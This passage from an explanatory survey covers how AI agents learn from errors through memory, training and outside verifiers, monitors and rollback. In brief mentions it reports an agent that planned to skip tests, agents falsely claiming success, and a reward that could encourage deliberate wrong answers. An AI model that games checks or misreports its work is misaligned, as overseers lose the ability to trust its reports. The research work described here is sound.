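An agent that recovers from an error may still make the same one in its next run. Suppose the agent booking the trip to Lisbon reads a room's terms and finds that the hotel site's "free cancellation" filter also returns rooms with a cancellation fee. It rejects the room and books another. Whether the next user benefits depends on where the lesson is kept. It can stay in the context of the current run, go into a stored memory that later runs read, or change the model's weights through training.

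### Context, memory and weights

An agent doesn't need to save a lesson that is already in its context. For example, the terms of the rejected room are still there when the agent looks at the next one. The agent decides what counts as an error, using whatever its tools return. The lesson disappears when the run ends, or earlier if compaction removes it. Duan and colleagues' agents resolved repeats of an error they had already resolved in the same run. If that was learning, it was learning from the context.

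The software can store a memory by having a model write a note after a run, such as "Read the room's terms, because the filter is unreliable". It then adds the note to the context of later runs on similar tasks. Whatever the note leaves out is lost, unless the software also keeps the trace. The software also needs a way to tell whether the run went wrong, such as a test with a known answer, feedback from the user, or an assessment by the same model that did the work.

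A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so an error changes them only if a developer keeps the trace and trains the model on it. The developer decides what counts as an error by choosing the training examples or the rule for rewarding answers.

### Trying the same task again

Much of the work on written lessons began with *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). After a failed attempt, a model reads the trace and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent then retries the same task with up to three of these notes in its context.

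An agent that used GPT-3 and wrote notes completed 130 of 134 simulated household tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that could also retry tasks but wrote no notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points behind. A common error was acting as if the agent held an object it had never picked up. The notes eliminated almost all of these errors.

The agent did not need an answer key for these tasks. In the best version, the software counted an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. But when agents answered questions using Wikipedia, they had the kind of answer key that Huang and colleagues criticised. Even so, agents that wrote notes did 8 points better than agents that only saw their previous attempt.

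### Taking lessons to new tasks

Reflexion's notes help with another attempt at the same task. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is designed to produce lessons that also help with different tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, then writes several short pieces of advice, drawing strategies from successes and warnings from failures. When a new task arrives, the software finds the most similar past tasks and adds their advice to the agent's instructions.

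The table shows the share of tasks completed on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites such as shops and forums. The earlier methods stored whole traces or successful routines.

| Model | No memory | Better of two earlier methods | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |

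On a set of real software bugs, ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 54.0 to 57.4 per cent.

The benchmarks' own checks produced these scores, which the agents never saw. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether an attempt had succeeded only 72.7 per cent of the time. The agent did about equally well with simulated judges that were right 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and did best with a perfect judge.

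Most of the benefit of memory on the shopping tasks came from successful runs. The agent completed 39.0 per cent of tasks without memory, 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes, and 49.7 per cent with lessons from failures as well. The last gain was about six tasks, so it could be luck.

Distilling lessons does not always work better than showing the agent similar past runs. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Distilled lessons could do better on web tasks, but several methods of producing them did worse on tool-calling tasks.

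### Learning only from failures

An agent that is new to a difficult job may have no successes to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied this situation with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agents learned only from failed runs, without being told that the runs had failed. The researchers tested ReasoningBank and two other methods, one that edits a document of instructions and one that edits guidance in the scaffolding.

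The agents completed some of the tasks they had failed when they tried again with the new lessons, but they rarely got better at unseen tasks and sometimes got worse. Giving three of the models 800 household tasks to learn from did not change this.

To find out why, the researchers read the lessons and looked for four kinds of fault. The table shows how often each occurred when the agents edited their scaffolding's guidance. The ranges cover household, customer-service and shopping tasks, and one lesson could have several faults.

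| Fault in the lesson | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| It recommends something that contributed to the failure | 20–32% | 28–30% |
| It blames the wrong cause | 25–39% | 32–44% |
| It drops a condition or overstates what the agent knows | 20–26% | 24–35% |
| It gives an instruction likely to cause more failures | 23–27% | 33–37% |

One agent should have gone back before making a new search, but it concluded that it should always go back from a results page. Another concluded that it should hand a customer to someone else after three failed explanations, even when it could still fix the problem.

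When the researchers removed the faulty lessons and kept only those they had checked by hand, agents recovered slightly more of the original tasks. On unseen tasks, these agents did no better than agents without lessons in four of five settings. Many correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

Qwen3.5-27B improved more on unseen tasks when it learned from successful runs than when it learned from failures. This was true even when the agent received the official verdict on each failure or had ten extra turns to investigate it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because a success shows a whole sequence of actions that works. But they took the successes from tasks the model had always completed and the failures from tasks it had always failed. Part of the advantage could therefore come from the difference in tasks, since lessons from easier tasks may apply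 more widely.

Other studies also suggest that failures are useful alongside successes, but a poor substitute for them. On planning and science tasks, *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) found that failed runs added useful guidance beyond what successful runs gave. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), agents that remembered only successes chose tools most precisely and finished in the fewest turns.

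### How memory carries errors into new runs

A stored run can do harm if the agent copies the errors in it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, the software showed the agent one to four similar runs from its memory. The more a stored task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output.

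All the agents started with a small set of examples. The table shows their success rates under different rules for adding new runs.

| Runs added to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

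Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new. An agent that copies a wrong route from memory produces another wrong route, which the software then stores as another example.

To check whether stored errors were responsible, the researchers showed the driving agent the same past tasks but replaced its stored routes with correct ones. Its performance improved at once. When the software stored every run, or every run the language model approved, the performance gap between the two versions widened as runs accumulated. Since only the stored routes differed, this is good evidence that old errors were causing new ones.

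The quality of the judge also mattered when the software deleted records that had led to poor results. Deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the software checked results against the correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when a language model judged them. Ouyang and colleagues found that the judge's errors did much less harm, perhaps because their agents received general advice, while Xiong and colleagues' agents received whole outputs to imitate.

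A lesson can also become wrong after the agent has learned it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models whose earlier experience was out of date. They succeeded 46 per cent of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves, and 88 per cent when the researchers had written the history of that task and included a step that checked the stored result. The agents copied the check, doing it in 84 per cent of runs, compared with 30 per cent after their own earlier task. Tests that use tidy, hand-written histories may therefore underestimate how often out-of-date experience makes agents fail.

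### Discarding the rule and keeping the run

Deleting a wrong rule may not remove the error, because runs that followed the rule remain in memory and a model may derive the same rule from them again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A rule's "parents" are the earlier rules that were in the agent's context during the runs it came from. Wang and colleagues found that rules linked to poor results more often had parents also linked to poor results. This is weak evidence that rules inherit errors, because difficult tasks could have made both the old and the new rules look bad.

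They solve this by keeping the traces and outcomes, writing new guidance for each task when it seems useful, and discarding that guidance afterwards. The table compares this with storing the guidance for reuse.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
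| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Stored rules can still help if they are correct. In a test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23 per cent without rules, 40 per cent with correct rules and 20 per cent with wrong ones. It apparently completed only about one task fewer with wrong rules than with none, a difference too small to show that they did harm. The test also can't show whether any harm would grow over many runs.

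### Training a model to correct itself

Developers can try to train the general skill of correcting errors into a model's weights. The obvious method is to collect wrong answers, pair each with a right one, and train the model to produce the right answer after seeing the wrong one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this can fail. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, then told it there might be an error and asked for a second answer.

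| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe, the researchers' method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

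The fourth row shows what the researchers call behaviour collapse. The model learned to leave every answer unchanged, which avoids spoiling right answers but also leaves wrong ones uncorrected.

The other problem is that training changes which errors the model makes, while the collected examples still contain the old ones. In this experiment, a model trained on fixed pairs got steadily better at correcting the old errors and worse at correcting its own. Training on pairs also raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3 to 59.8 per cent. But when it reviewed its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1 per cent on the first attempt to 54.3 per cent on the second.

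SCoRe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a program rewards the right ones, so the model practises on the errors it currently makes. Training can still collapse into the model repeating its first answer, because it earns the full reward if that answer was right. To counter this, SCoRe begins with a stage that rewards the second answer while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training.

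In the next stage, the program rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores for the first and second answers, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, the total score is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. On these scores alone, the model would gain by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then correcting it. There is no sign that it did this, since its first answers were right 60.0 per cent of the time with or without the bonus.

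The model trained with SCoRe gave far better second answers than the untrained model, but much of the improvement was already in its first answers. It corrected about one in seven of its wrong answers, up from about one in ten before training. Kumar and colleagues trained it for only one round of correction, and both Gemini models are now several generations old.

Newer reasoning models have learned to recheck their work through training with simpler rewards. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded mainly for correct final answers had begun to stop and re-examine its steps. Rechecking may help more in this setting because the model can correct a draft before its answer is scored. Training on examples of recovery also helped Hu and colleagues' desktop agent recognise more of its errors, but the agent still often failed to repair the damage.

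### How people learn from errors

People can learn a great deal from errors if their training is designed for it. In error-management training, learners explore a task with little guidance, and the instructor tells them to expect errors and treat them as useful. In 2008 the psychologists Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined earlier studies of this method, many of which taught people to use software. On average, people trained this way did better afterwards than people taught to avoid errors or left to explore without encouragement. The advantage was larger on new kinds of task than on tasks like those they had practised. Zhao and colleagues' agents showed the opposite pattern, recovering old tasks without improving on new ones. The comparison is loose, though, because the human learners could also learn from their successes.

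In experiments that Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe published in 2001, people answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence and then saw the correct answers, which they needed in order to fix their errors. On a later test, they were more likely to have corrected the errors they had been most confident about. Surprise may have made them pay more attention, or they may have known more about those subjects to begin with.

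These corrections don't always last. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh found in 2011 that people who had forgotten a correction after a week were more likely to return to an error if they had originally been confident in it. People can also strengthen an error by practising it. Amy Beth Warriner and Karin Humphreys reported in 2008 that the longer people struggled for a word on the tip of their tongue, the more likely they were to get stuck on it again two days later.

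Like agents, people often learn less from failure than from success. In 2019 Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach gave people questions with two possible answers, so being told "wrong" revealed the right answer as clearly as being told "right". People still learned less when told they were wrong, apparently because failure hurt their self-esteem and they stopped paying attention. They learned more from other people's failures than from their own. A 2013 study by Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino found that heart surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their failures, but more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. An agent presumably has no self-esteem to protect, so its difficulty with failures probably has other causes, such as misidentifying the step that caused the failure.

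### Copying a lesson to every agent

Agents can share a lesson more easily than people can. To learn from a colleague's failure, a surgeon has to hear about it, understand it and remember it. But if a developer puts the note about the hotel site's filter into a shared memory, every agent that reads it can immediately avoid the error. A change to the weights reaches every copy of the updated model.

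Wrong lessons spread as easily as correct ones, and a lesson that helps one model can hurt another. Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL, a method that compares failed and successful runs to derive general rules. On household tasks, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate from 70.4 to 88.0 per cent but cut Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3 to 7.2 per cent. Developers therefore need to test lessons on each model that will use them.

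One of the three methods that Zhao and colleagues studied includes such a test. It accepts a new set of instructions only if the agent does better with it on separate tasks. Performance on unseen tasks fluctuated less with this method than with the other two, but still improved little.

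## Which outside checks catch what the agent misses?

If an agent misreads a date early in a run, every later step may be consistent with the wrong date, so the agent may not find the error by rereading its trace. A verifier is a test, program, second model or person that checks the agent's work from outside. It is most useful when it adds information the agent lacked or overlooked. For example, the airline's booking record shows which date the agent booked.

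### Five kinds of verifier

The first four verifiers in the table are roughly in order of how much information they add.

| Verifier | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executable test | What the work does when it runs | Cases for which nobody wrote a test |
| Query of the system's state | What is really in the database or booking | Whether the user wanted that |
| Retrieved source | Evidence from outside the model | Errors in the source, or a claim that goes beyond it |
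| Second model | A fresh reading, and perhaps different training | Errors that both models tend to make |
| Person | Often the goal itself, or knowledge of the subject | Plausible errors in a long record |

A person could be the best or the worst outside check, depending on how much they know about the task. The user who asked for the trip to Lisbon knows best what they wanted, while a stranger who reads the trace may know less about the task than the agent did.

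### Tests, databases and sources

An executable test runs the agent's work and compares the result with an expected one, so whether the work passes doesn't depend on how convincing the agent's explanation is. If an agent writes a function that counts the nights between two dates, a test can call it with 14 May and 17 May and check that it returns 3.

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. In 2025 Boxi Yu and colleagues generated extra tests for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, and found 345 proposed fixes that passed the original tests but were wrong. An agent with access to the tests may also cheat, like the OpenAI agent mentioned earlier that planned to skip them.

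A faulty test can also reject correct work, and such faults are hard to spot. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected records of 50 failed runs and had people label the cause of each. Sometimes the benchmark was at fault, for example because the grading did not match the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 5 per cent of these benchmark faults on its first reading. When told to look for evidence it had not yet examined, it found 50 per cent, with no false alarms. A tool built to audit benchmarks found 83 per cent, but about half of its warnings were wrong.

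A program can check what an agent did by querying the system's state instead of relying on the agent's account. After the agent reports that it has booked a hotel, for example, the program can look up the booking in the hotel's system and read the dates, price and cancellation terms. In Advani's study of customer-service agents, a program like this exposed the false claims of success.

That program had the correct final state to compare with, which a developer seldom has for a real customer's request. Without it, a program can still check general rules, such as whether a booking exists and costs less than £600. But if the program takes the expected dates from the agent's notes, it may miss a wrong date that appears in both the notes and the booking.

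A source check compares each claim with a document that should support it. DRIFT, a tool built by Wang and colleagues, does this using the evidence in an agent's trace. One model lists the agent's claims and notes where later steps rely on them. Further checks rate the support for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and identify which unsupported claims affected the answer.

DRIFT can find errors that a check of the final answer would miss. Of the runs that ended with a correct answer, 36.9 per cent contained at least one harmful error. But DRIFT works only with the evidence the agent collected. If a web page gives the wrong year for a snooker match and the agent copies it, the claim will look well supported.

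### Finding the error in another agent's trace

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with ordinary prompting on 1,000 traces, which experts had divided into an average of about 12 passages each and marked for errors. Each model read the question and the trace and listed the passages that contained errors.

The table gives two measures. F1 combines the share of flagged passages that contained errors with the share of errors that the model flagged, and is high only if both are high. The other is how often the earliest passage the model flagged contained the first error.

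| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error found, plain prompt | First error found, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 48.4% | 15.7% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5% | 50.5% | 10.3% | 23.7% |
| Claude Sonnet (the paper gives both 4.5 and 4.6) | 21.9% | 54.9% | 11.3% | 24.1% |

Picking one of 12 passages at random would find the first error about 8 per cent of the time, so the plain prompts did only slightly better than guessing. On the 400 hardest traces, they found the first error in 2 to 9 per cent of cases. Running the models inside the coding agents Codex and Claude Code helped in some cases and hurt in others. DRIFT's largest gain came from listing the claims, and checking their support added less.

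Models have similar difficulty with the longer traces in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Its 148 traces come from agents doing web research and fixing software, and experts marked 841 errors in them. Joint accuracy measures how often a model gives both the right location and the right type of error. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight models, reached 18 per cent on the research traces and 5 per cent on the software traces, or about 11 per cent overall. Some traces were too long for the models' context windows.

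Newer models do little better on a single reading. On the same benchmark, Raj and colleagues measured joint accuracy of 14.3 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 13.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Both models used tools to search the trace, so the comparison with the 2025 results is only approximate.

These models often settled on a plausible explanation before they had read all the relevant evidence. Raj and colleagues therefore gave them three more turns, telling them each time to challenge their diagnosis and look at parts of the record they had not examined. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose to 20.7 per cent and Opus 4.8's to 15.2 per cent, compared with 17.0 and 13.5 per cent when they were told only to reconsider.

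The same instruction lowered GPT-5.5's score from 51.6 to 43.7 per cent on a set of traces with a median length of only 2,400 tokens, where there was little left to read. This resembles the earlier finding that models asked to review an answer often replace a right one with a wrong one.

Specialised tools have not solved the problem either. In *AgentCompass*, Kartik, Sapra and colleagues (2025) tested their company's monitoring tool on TRAIL and reported scores of 23.9 per cent on the research traces and 5.1 per cent on the software traces. They also say it found real errors that the human annotators had missed, but this is the developer's own claim.

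*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the middle step of a TRAIL trace finds the marked error in 10 per cent of research traces and 3 per cent of software traces. By comparison, GPT-4o never found the exact step, though it came within two steps in 18 per cent of traces. GPT-4o is an old model, and it received only each step's name, status and attributes.

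A verifier can sometimes catch an error without locating it. For example, it can reject a hotel booking with the wrong number of nights without knowing which step caused the mistake. In Deshpande and colleagues' test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a joint accuracy of 4.7 per cent on the research traces, but its overall quality scores for those traces correlated at 0.74 with people's scores. The other models' correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. A model that is poor at diagnosis may therefore still help decide which runs a person should inspect.

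### How shared errors weaken a check

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A checker rejects 80 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones. It therefore accepts 20 wrong outputs and 855 right ones, so 2.3 per cent of the accepted outputs are wrong. In general,

share of accepted outputs that are wrong = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

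Here e is the share of outputs that are wrong before checking, d is the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects, and f is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

Now suppose the checker shares the agent's misconceptions and can't detect half of the 100 errors. It accepts all 50 of those and rejects 80 per cent of the other 50, so 60 wrong outputs get through. The share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises to 6.6 per cent. Adding a second checker that misses the same errors helps very little.

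| Checking | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One checker with no blind spot | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| One checker blind to half the errors | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Two independent checkers with no blind spot | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Two checkers blind to the same half | 52 | 812 | 6.0% |

One checker also rejects 45 correct outputs, and two reject about 88. With the blind spot, a single checker rejects 40 wrong outputs, fewer than the 45 correct ones it rejects.

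A developer who tests a checker only on obvious errors might measure a rejection rate of 80 per cent and expect similar performance in use, when the checker will actually do worse. The test set needs to contain errors that the agent made.

### Measured correlations between models

Models tended to err on the same items in both Dar's security task and the coloured-grid puzzles. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg looked for shared errors in more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated, even when the models came from different companies.

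These figures don't directly measure the size of a checker's blind spot, because a model that answers a question wrongly might still recognise the same error when checking someone else's work. The models Tsui tested similarly corrected users' errors more readily than their own.

A panel of several models should help if their errors are independent. Raj and colleagues tested this on TRAIL by combining the findings of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 by majority vote. The panel scored 43.1 per cent for identifying the types of error, compared with 48.2 per cent for Opus 4.8 alone and 42.9 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone.

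Correlated errors may explain the panel's poor result, but Raj and colleagues did not measure the correlation. Majority voting could also explain the result, because a vote discards a correct finding that only one model makes. Four readings by the same model, combined by majority vote, also did worse than one reading.

Developers can reduce shared errors by giving the checker different information. A second model that reads only the agent's summary is unlikely to notice a wrong date, but it can easily compare the dates if it has the user's original message and the booking record. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the checker also prevents it from copying mistakes in that reasoning, a real risk given that wrong drafts strongly influenced the models in Cheng and colleagues' study.

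### Monitors that give guidance during a run

A verifier that inspects finished work can't prevent a payment the agent has already made. Some developers therefore use live monitors, which read the trace during the run and send the agent advice.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents at Meta. Every few steps, a model reads the trace and looks for departures from the user's instructions, loops, and repeated failures to use a tool correctly. If it finds one, the software adds advice to the agent's context as a system reminder. In one case, a user had asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent began reading the code without it. After the reminder, the agent used the tool. The monitor runs in parallel, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

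Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9 per cent of runs with one intervention and 79.1 per cent of runs with several. These figures are weak evidence of the advice's value, because agents often recover unaided and a run in which the first intervention fails is likely to receive another, which moves it out of the one-intervention group. A language model also judged which runs had recovered. When people checked some of the runs it had labelled as recovered, they agreed with about 86 per cent of the labels.

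A 15-day randomised comparison gives better evidence. Meta turned the monitor on for half of its traffic and off for the other half.

| Measure | Change with the monitor on |
|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that failed | Down 4.2%, from 5.29% to 5.07% |
| Text processed per session | Down 5.3% |
| Interventions by engineers per session | Down 4.2% |
| Running time per session | Down 4.3%, which could be chance |

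The benefits were real but much smaller than the recovery rates suggest. The measures also don't show whether the final code was better. Of the agents that did not recover, 37 per cent had ignored the advice. Some advice arrived after the agent had already solved the problem, and some created more work for the user by leading the agent to stop and ask a question.

### The cost of needless interruptions

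*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a monitor intervenes too readily. The system first checks whether the agent's next action has a valid format, and if it doesn't, the agent has to rewrite it. If the format is valid, a model reads the last five rounds of reasoning, action and result, and looks for loops or unsupported conclusions.

When Sentry finds such a problem, it retrieves up to five lessons from earlier recoveries and uses them to advise the agent. It then monitors the next ten rounds and saves a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered. The agent never sees the full collection of lessons.

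The table gives scores out of 100 for agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Ji and colleagues ran their own version of Wink, so its results may not apply to Meta's system.

| Tasks | Agent alone | With Wink | With Sentry | Sentry without its check that help is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shopping | 17.0 | 26.4 | 46.8 | 13.6 |
| Using everyday apps | 25.6 | 27.6 | 38.5 | 23.7 |
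| Fixing software | 20 | 18 | 30 | not reported |
| Replayed web tasks | 42.0 | 37.0 | 73.6 | not reported |

Without the check, the agents did worse with Sentry than they did alone. One run with another monitor shows how this can happen. The monitor warned the agent whenever its actions left a web page unchanged, which helped an agent that was stuck in a search. In a later task, an agent chose the right options for a product, which also left the page unchanged. The same warning made it leave the page, lose the options and buy the product without them.

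Even Sentry's advice was sometimes unnecessary or harmful. Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry was about to advise the agent, then let one copy continue with the advice and the other without it. The agent recovered in 60.5 per cent of copies with advice and 33.5 per cent without. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and worse in 25. This is strong evidence that the advice helped on average. Chance could account for some of the 25 worse results.

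The same model served as the agent, the monitor and the judge of recovery. This need not conflict with the argument about shared errors, because Sentry adds information: the rules for valid actions, lessons from earlier tasks, and a direct question about the last few steps. Its judgements matched those of human annotators in 86.0 per cent of decisions about whether to intervene and 81.8 per cent of judgements about recovery. Ji and colleagues found a similar benefit with GPT-OSS-120B but did not test the leading commercial models.

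With Sentry, the models processed 54 per cent more text. A monitor could avoid some of this extra processing by waiting when an agent is likely to recover on its own, and Duan and colleagues built a predictor for this purpose.

### Double-checks, checklists and fresh eyes

Hospitals and airlines have used outside checks on people for decades. Whether those checks will work on agents depends on which causes of error they were designed for.

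Double-checking relies on two people rarely making the same error. In a 2018 simulation by Amy Douglass and colleagues, nurses working alone noticed a wrong vial 54 per cent of the time, while pairs always noticed it. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, nurses alone noticed 9 per cent of the time and pairs 33 per cent. Two people can evidently both miss an arithmetic error that looks plausible.

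The second person also has to work independently. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied more than 5,000 doses given to children in hospital. In nearly all the double-checks, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and these checks were not associated with fewer errors than a single nurse's check. Two copies of the same model are less independent than two nurses, because they share all their training. Showing the second copy the first one's answer reduces the benefit further.

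Checklists are meant for people who know what to do but sometimes forget a step. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals that adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The study had no separate control group, and David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths when 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists. Part of the difference may be due to how carefully staff used the checklists.

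Agents also miss steps, so a checklist can help, but giving them the list may not be enough. When Serval repeated a task's rules before every step, a small model made more errors. A program can enforce a checklist more reliably, for example by blocking payment until it has confirmed that the booking allows free cancellation.

Review by a newcomer assumes that the first person has become fixed on an idea. In Woods's study, newcomers discovered the nuclear crews' misjudgements. A new session with the same model has none of the earlier errors in its context, but it has the same weights, so a misconception from training remains. A person or a different model may catch that misconception, but only if they don't share it.

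Some precautions that work for people serve no purpose with a model. Rotating staff guards against fatigue, which a model doesn't have, although starting a new session can help when its context has grown long. Checking only the hard parts also assumes that errors occur mostly there, as people's tend to.

### Reviewers who trust the machine too much

A person is often the last check, and usually the slowest. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each trace. Someone who has to review dozens of runs a day will be tempted to accept whatever looks right.

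Psychologists use "automation bias" to mean excessive trust in a machine's output. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, the people who relied on the aid missed the event about 41 per cent of the time. People without the aid missed about 3 per cent of the same events. Both groups had the instruments in front of them.

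Wrong suggestions mislead experienced reviewers too, though less often than inexperienced ones. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent.

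A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a similar effect with language models. Doctors who received diagnostic advice from ChatGPT that included deliberate errors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who received correct advice. All the doctors had been trained to use AI. The trial had only 44 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

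People in these studies had the information they needed to disagree, but reviewers of an agent's trace may not. In Gurram's study, for example, people accepted invented tool results because the results looked plausible. A record of which tools ran would have shown that the results were invented. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the agent's, which prevents them from relying on it but can take as long as doing the task themselves.

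## How can an agent's error be undone?

How an agent's error, such as a wrong booking or a broken file, can be fixed depends on what the agent changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. Software can always restore the context by cutting the text back to an earlier point, but it can undo only some of the agent's effects on the world.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

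An action is reversible if software can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if a new action can offset its effects. It is irreversible if neither is possible, or if the remedy would cost too much.

| Class | Example | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing a file that has a saved copy | Rollback to the saved copy |
| Compensable | Booking a hotel with free cancellation | A compensating action, here cancelling for a refund |
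| Irreversible | Sending an email | Preview, confirmation or refusal beforehand |

An action's class can change over time. If a hotel allows free cancellation until 7 May, the booking is compensable until then and may be irreversible afterwards. Developers can also change it, for example by having software move files to a backup disk when an agent tries to delete them.

A model could easily get such details wrong. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore proposes declaring a class for each tool call in a registry, so that fixed rules determine whether the call can be undone.

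### Returning to a saved state

Rollback needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the state at some moment. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that uses the version-control program Git to save an agent's working folder after every step. To roll back, the system deletes files the agent has added since the checkpoint and restores those the agent has changed or deleted. It can't undo actions that take effect outside the folder, such as sending an email.

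The clearest evidence that rollback helps comes from cloud computing. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair failures in cloud systems. Before each attempt at a repair, the software records the state of the system and its severity:

severity = w₁ × (active alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts toward severity. An attempt can include up to 20 commands, and the software refuses any command it can't undo. If severity ends no higher than it began, the software keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them, starting with the latest. In one example, an attempt raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15. In another, severity goes from 12 to 18 and then down to 9, and the software keeps the result. The agent can therefore shut down a service temporarily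 to repair it.

The table compares three versions of the system on 13 simulated failures. All used GPT-4o, now an old model.

| Version | Failures repaired | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4% | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Several attempts without undo | 23.1% | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Several attempts with undo | 69.2% | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Without undo, each new attempt started from whatever the last one had left, and retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Retrying with undo solved seven more. The difference is large, but the test had only 13 problems. On a second benchmark, the system solved half of the 18 problems, but it often relied on restarting components, which cleared the artificial faults but might not clear real ones.

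Some companies already use agents to run their cloud systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) notes that every report of this use comes from the company that built the agent and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

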